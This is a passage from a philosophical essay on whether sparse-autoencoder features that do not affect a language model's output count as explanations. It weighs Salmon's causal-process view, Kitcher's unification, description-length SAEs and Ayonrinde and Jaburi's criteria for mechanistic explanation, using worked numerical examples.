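Salmon's account of causal processes would not exclude inert features, because a network can transmit information that has no effect on its output. Suppose an early layer writes a component $a_1$ into the residual stream. Later layers neither change it nor use it, and the final matrix that turns the activation into logits gives it a weight of zero. If an experimenter adds 3 to $a_1$ at layer 6, the extra 3 is still there at the last layer without further intervention, but every logit stays the same.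 By Salmon's test, the component transmits a mark and therefore belongs to a causal process, even one that reaches the point where the network computes its output.

Here $a_1$ is like the chalk on the billiard ball in Hitchcock's example, since a full list of the processes leading up to the output would include it even though it doesn't affect the output. The argument about SAEs therefore takes its general aim from Salmon but needs Woodward's test of what makes a difference to separate inert features from the rest.

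In GPT-2, even a component that no weight reads can slightly affect the output, because the model rescales each activation to a standard size before using it. Suppose $a_1$ is 3 and the whole activation has length 6. Removing $a_1$ reduces the length to about 5.2, so rescaling makes the other components, and therefore the differences between logits, about 15 per cent larger. If two tokens' logits differ by 1, the probability of the more likely one rises from about 73 to 76 per cent, a KL divergence of about 0.002. Changing $a_1$ to $-3$ instead would leave the length unchanged and have no effect. The output therefore depends slightly on the component's size, but not on the information it carries.

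### Unifying the wrong thing

A defender of unification can accept that inert features don't explain the output but deny that this has anything to do with causes. On this view, a local dictionary fails because it unifies the wrong explanandum. Researchers trained it to summarise activations, so it includes features that are irrelevant to the output. The best summary of how outputs depend on inputs would leave those features out.

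Kitcher's preference for deriving the same conclusions from fewer patterns supports this. Suppose the output is $a_2$. One account has patterns for deriving both $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the input, while another has only the pattern for $a_2$. If the conclusions we want are outputs, both accounts yield all of them, but the second uses fewer patterns. The second is therefore better by Kitcher's standard, without any appeal to causes, just as a theory of dissolving salt is better without spells.

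Kitcher saw a problem with this kind of reasoning. Someone could keep an unwanted derivation by contriving patterns that include it and still score as well as the alternatives. Here, a single pattern could derive $a_1$ and $a_2$ together, so that dropping $a_1$ no longer reduces the number of patterns. Measuring the length of the account instead of counting its patterns prevents this, because the clause about $a_1$ adds length whether or not it has its own pattern. The reply is therefore strongest when it is about compression, which also makes it directly relevant to SAEs.

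### What a description-length SAE compresses

Ayonrinde and colleagues have proposed choosing SAEs in just this way. They measure an SAE by its description length, the number of bits needed to send the feature strengths and the decoder, and look for the shortest description that keeps some error below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min\ \mathrm{DL}(\text{SAE})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Loss}(x,\hat x)<\varepsilon$$

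In practice, they train a range of SAEs that meet the tolerance, round the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and calculate how many bits each SAE then needs. The tolerance limits either the squared error of the reconstruction or the cross-entropy loss of the model when it runs on the reconstruction.

The choice between these tolerances determines what happens to inert content. Suppose that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent and follow bell curves with variances 9 and 1, and that the output is $a_2$. Information theory gives a lower limit on the average number of bits needed to send a quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ while keeping the average squared error at $D$:

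$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

With $D=0.01$, sending $a_1$ takes at least 4.9 bits and sending $a_2$ takes at least 3.3.

| Tolerance applies to | Bits for $a_1$ | Bits for $a_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components of the activation | 4.9 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| The output only | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

About 60 per cent of the shortest description of the activation describes a component that doesn't affect the output. The shortest description that preserves the output omits that component. This example illustrates the unificationist's point. For checking that a description preserves the output, a tolerance on KL divergence would be better than one on cross-entropy loss, which can miss changes in the output.

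In the paper's one experiment, which uses squared error, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared those that reconstructed the digits about equally well. SAEs with few features and many active at once learned small patches or dots. SAEs with a very large dictionary and few active features learned something close to whole digits from the data. The shortest description lay between these extremes, with features that resembled pen strokes and could appear in several digits. This result concerns a good description of digits, and the experiment did not test whether any feature affected a network's output.

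Description length is also a better guide than sparsity to whether a dictionary should split features. Suppose that two properties, A and B, each occur 10 per cent of the time. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. Either dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly. If the properties are independent, the two-feature dictionary has 0.20 active features on average, and identifying the active ones takes 0.938 bits. The three-feature dictionary is slightly sparser, with 0.19 active features, but takes 0.954 bits, so description length favours the two-feature dictionary. If A and B always occur together, description length favours a single combined feature, which takes 0.469 bits.

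But this choice depends on how often A and B occur together in the data, not on whether later layers read them separately, as they did with colour and shape in the earlier example. Applying the tolerance to the output instead would not help, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly and so give the same output. Limiting damage to the output can remove inert features, but it does not ensure that the remaining features are the units the network uses.

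Ayonrinde and colleagues say that SAE features need not be the true factors that generated the data. They also define explanation very broadly. Any statement counts if knowing it gives some information about the phenomenon, so a barometer reading would explain a storm. For interpretability, they add a requirement called independent additivity: we should be able to understand each feature separately, so that an explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their individual explanations. This makes a dictionary easier to read, but an inert feature can easily satisfy it, because a feature that affects nothing downstream can't interact with other features there.

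### Adding interventions to the data

Researchers can't learn how a network works from a summary of its inputs and outputs alone, because two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways would have the same shortest summary. A unificationist who wants to explain how the network works therefore has to add to the data, most obviously with a record of what happens to the output when experimenters change the network's activations.

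This addition can bring features back as well as exclude them. In the earlier example of redundant features, the output is $\min(1,f_1+f_2)$. Suppose that on ordinary text $f_1$ and $f_2$ are always equal, and are either 0 or 1. The output then always equals $f_1$, so the shortest summary of ordinary behaviour includes $f_1$ and leaves out $f_2$. But if an experimenter sets $f_1$ to 0 while $f_2$ is 1, the output stays at 1, not 0 as the summary implies. A summary that also covers this experiment has to include both features. If a component $a_1$ is truly inert, however, no intervention on it changes the output, so one short statement that the output depends only on $a_2$ covers every experiment on $a_1$.

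A unificationist who adds these results largely concedes Salmon's point in practice. The results record what makes a difference when we intervene, so a good summary of them will be a causal model of the network, whatever we call it. Someone who says that the best unifying account would omit inert features *once it covers interventions* agrees that we have to find out what the output depends on, which is all the weak form of the objection requires.

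A unificationist like Kitcher could disagree with Salmon about what causes are. He could treat the results of interventions as further facts to organise, and hold that we call $a_2$ a cause because the best system derives outputs from it. He could also point out that we can't identify causes from experiments alone, because we have to decide which experiments to trust.

Kitcher illustrates this problem with two billiard balls that collide on a transparent table, lit from above so that their shadows cross on the floor. The collision changes the path of the second ball. If we compare collisions with near misses, the crossing of the shadows also seems to change the path of the second shadow, since in a near miss the shadows don't meet and each continues in a straight line. Salmon preferred a different experiment, in which the balls still collide but a lamp below the table removes the first ball's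 shadow. The second shadow still turns, so the crossing didn't cause the turn. Kitcher asks what justifies choosing this experiment. We could just as well take away the first ball and push the second one when they would have collided. The second ball would still turn, and by the same reasoning we might conclude that collisions don't change the paths of balls.

This is a serious problem for explaining how people first acquired causal knowledge, but much less so for studying a neural network. Comparing texts on which a feature is active with texts on which it isn't is like comparing collisions with near misses, because the texts differ in many other ways. Setting the feature to zero while keeping the rest of the activation the same is like using the lamp. We know why the second test is better without having to work out the network's wiring from experiments, because engineers specified the order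 of its computations and we can read its weights.

The wiring doesn't determine which interventions should count. If we include every possible change to every number, no summary much shorter than the network itself will cover all the results. Someone who thinks in terms of causes faces the same choice. If both sides consider only values that occur on ordinary text, they will exclude the same features. They will then disagree only about whether causes exist independently of our efforts to organise what we know, and studying SAEs is unlikely to resolve that.

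### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions that an explanation of a network has to meet to be a valid mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it, such as the prompts, the tools or the method of choosing a token from the output probabilities.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network.
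- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step and without gaps, from the beginning to the phenomenon.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that tests could show to be wrong.

They cite Salmon's 1984 book for the ontic condition and his later history of the subject, among other works, for the causal-mechanistic one. Two of their examples show that an explanation can meet one condition without meeting the other. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms, but skips the steps from the atoms to the weight.

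An account of the output that cites an inert feature can meet three of these conditions. It can concern only the network, refer to a real component of the activation, and make testable predictions about when the feature will be active. It fails the causal-mechanistic condition because the feature does not affect the output. The same description might meet all four conditions as an account of the activation if it also traced the feature back through the earlier layers to the input.

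The ontic condition raises the question of how we know that a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, it would be a strange coincidence if an account predicted a network's activations very well at each layer without roughly matching what is inside the network.

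Good compression is only a limited defence of inert features. It does seem to show that the dictionary has found something real, but only in the sense that its features match something in the activations. Heap and colleagues found interpretable features even in networks with random weights, where the structure came largely from the text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that the activations count as representations under causal intervention, in Harding's sense, which means that the network has to use them. An inert feature fails that test however well it predicts the activations.

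They also argue that although understanding often involves compressing what we know, explanations are not "merely" compressions, because a zip file of some data need not help us understand the data any better. They conclude that an explanation is a compression that makes something easier to understand. This excludes the zip file but not an inert feature, which may be short and clear. A feature that responds to recipes is easy to understand whether or not it affects the output. Only the causal-mechanistic condition excludes an inert feature as an explanation of the output.

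### Free parameters

Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise inert features without using that condition. They say the strengths of such features are "effectively free parameters", which makes the explanation too easy to vary. The idea comes from Deutsch, who thinks every detail of a good explanation has a function, so we can't change the details and still account for the facts.

His example is a Greek myth about the seasons, in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone makes her yearly visit to Hades. The myth makes the testable but false prediction that winter comes to the whole Earth at the same time. Even if the prediction were true, the myth would be a poor explanation, because we could replace the characters with others and predict the same thing. We can't vary the explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis in this way, because changing the tilt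 changes the predicted seasons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score for an explanation $E$:

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

Suppose we explain the output using features for $a_1$ and $a_2$, and each feature adds 10 to the complexity. If $a_1$ is inert, deleting its feature raises the score by 10 without changing the accuracy, so the original explanation was easy to vary. The feature's strength is a free parameter in the sense that we can change it without changing the accuracy or the complexity. Since changing the strength doesn't raise the score, the formula penalizes the feature only because we can delete it.

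Whether the dictionary passes Deutsch's test, that a good explanation is hard to vary, depends on what it is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain the activations, it may pass, because deleting the feature for $a_1$ makes it much less accurate. Applying the test therefore requires first choosing what is to be explained, as it does for unification.

For an inert feature, this diagnosis and the causal one agree about the output. They can disagree about other cases if the data come only from ordinary text. One such case is an unread copy, where $a_1$ always equals $a_2$ but the network reads only $a_2$. An account that predicts the output from $a_1$ is just as accurate and simple as one that uses $a_2$, and no small edit improves it, but changing $a_1$ has no effect on the output. Features that back each other up pose the opposite problem. We can delete one of them from the account and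 still predict every ordinary output, although both are part of how the network works.

| Account of the output | Could we shorten it and predict ordinary outputs as well? | Does everything it cites affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ alone | No | Yes |
| $a_2$ and an inert $a_1$ | Yes | No |
| An unread copy of $a_2$ | No | No |
| Two features that back each other up | Yes | Yes |

The unread copy is the more worrying case for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. An account based on the copy would pass every test on ordinary text, but editing the copy would not change what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can still reject this account, because they require an explanation to be causal-mechanistic before they ask how good it is. The hard-to-vary test is not enough without that condition. Adding interventions to the data would also remove both disagreements, because the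 account based on the copy would make false predictions, and an account with only one of the two backup features would fail whenever an experimenter removed that feature.

Unlike Salmon's view, the test does give grounds for objecting to inert content even within a complete causal account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input as a valid causal-mechanistic explanation, since it omits no step. The record would include $a_1$, as a full list of Salmon's processes would. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think it a poor explanation, because it is enormously complex and because changing a single weight slightly would usually make no difference to the model's performance. Salmon would need Hitchcock's criticism and Woodward's test to object to the inert content.

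They rate SAEs in general as only moderately good at producing explanations that are causal-mechanistic and hard to vary. They see a similar looseness in the habit of enlarging dictionaries or allowing more active features without a clear reason. They think description length gives some guidance on size, but consider it an open question how to make sure that SAEs pick out features that are causally relevant to what the model does.

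### What an inert feature can still explain

Whether a feature explains something depends on the question. Bas van Fraassen, whose theory Kitcher discusses, held that every why-question contains a contrast. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said it was because that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Similarly, a feature that helps explain why a model wrote "However" rather than "Finally" may be irrelevant to why it began a new sentence. To call a feature inert without qualification, researchers would have to test it against every contrast that matters to them, which is a good reason to measure changes in the model's whole output distribution.

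Inert features can't be made to explain a model's output by giving "why" a special sense. Kitcher and Salmon objected to van Fraassen that, without limits on what counts as relevant, any true statement can explain any other, because we can always define a kind of relevance that holds between the two. We can ask a different question, but if we ask why the model gave its output, we can't also choose what is relevant to it.

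An inert feature can help explain the activation. Suppose the activation has a large component along some direction whenever the text is a recipe. The recipe then explains the component, and the feature identifies both. We can test this explanation by rewriting the recipe as a legal notice of similar length and checking whether the component disappears. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe features as causal results of the input in this sense. The text and the earlier layers produce the activation, and the SAE calculates the feature's strength from it afterwards, so the strength is not itself a cause of the activation.

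It is less accurate to say that the feature explains what the input contained. If the feature is active, we can infer that the text is probably a recipe, just as we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the feature doesn't make the text a recipe. That evidence can still be useful to someone who wants to know what kinds of text a model is receiving, even if the model doesn't use the information.

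A feature that one network doesn't use can also matter to another. Suppose a company trains a small classifier on the last layer's activations to detect requests for medical advice, and the classifier relies on a component that the language model doesn't use. Removing the component would change the classifier's decisions but not the model's text, so the feature is inert only with respect to the model's output. The same could happen within a single model if further training made a later layer use the component.

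Knowing that a component is inert can explain why the output stays the same when the component is changed. In the layer-10 experiment, for example, GPT-2's predictions hardly changed because the later layers barely respond to that direction. This explanation mentions an inert direction, but it relies on a fact about the later layers. If they had been sensitive to that direction, the predictions would have changed.

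Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that stopping at the activations is risky. They ask whether counting and classifying a model's features differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. Such a catalogue can be accurate, and later theories may depend on it. But a catalogue from a local dictionary leaves out, among other things, which features affect the rest of the network.
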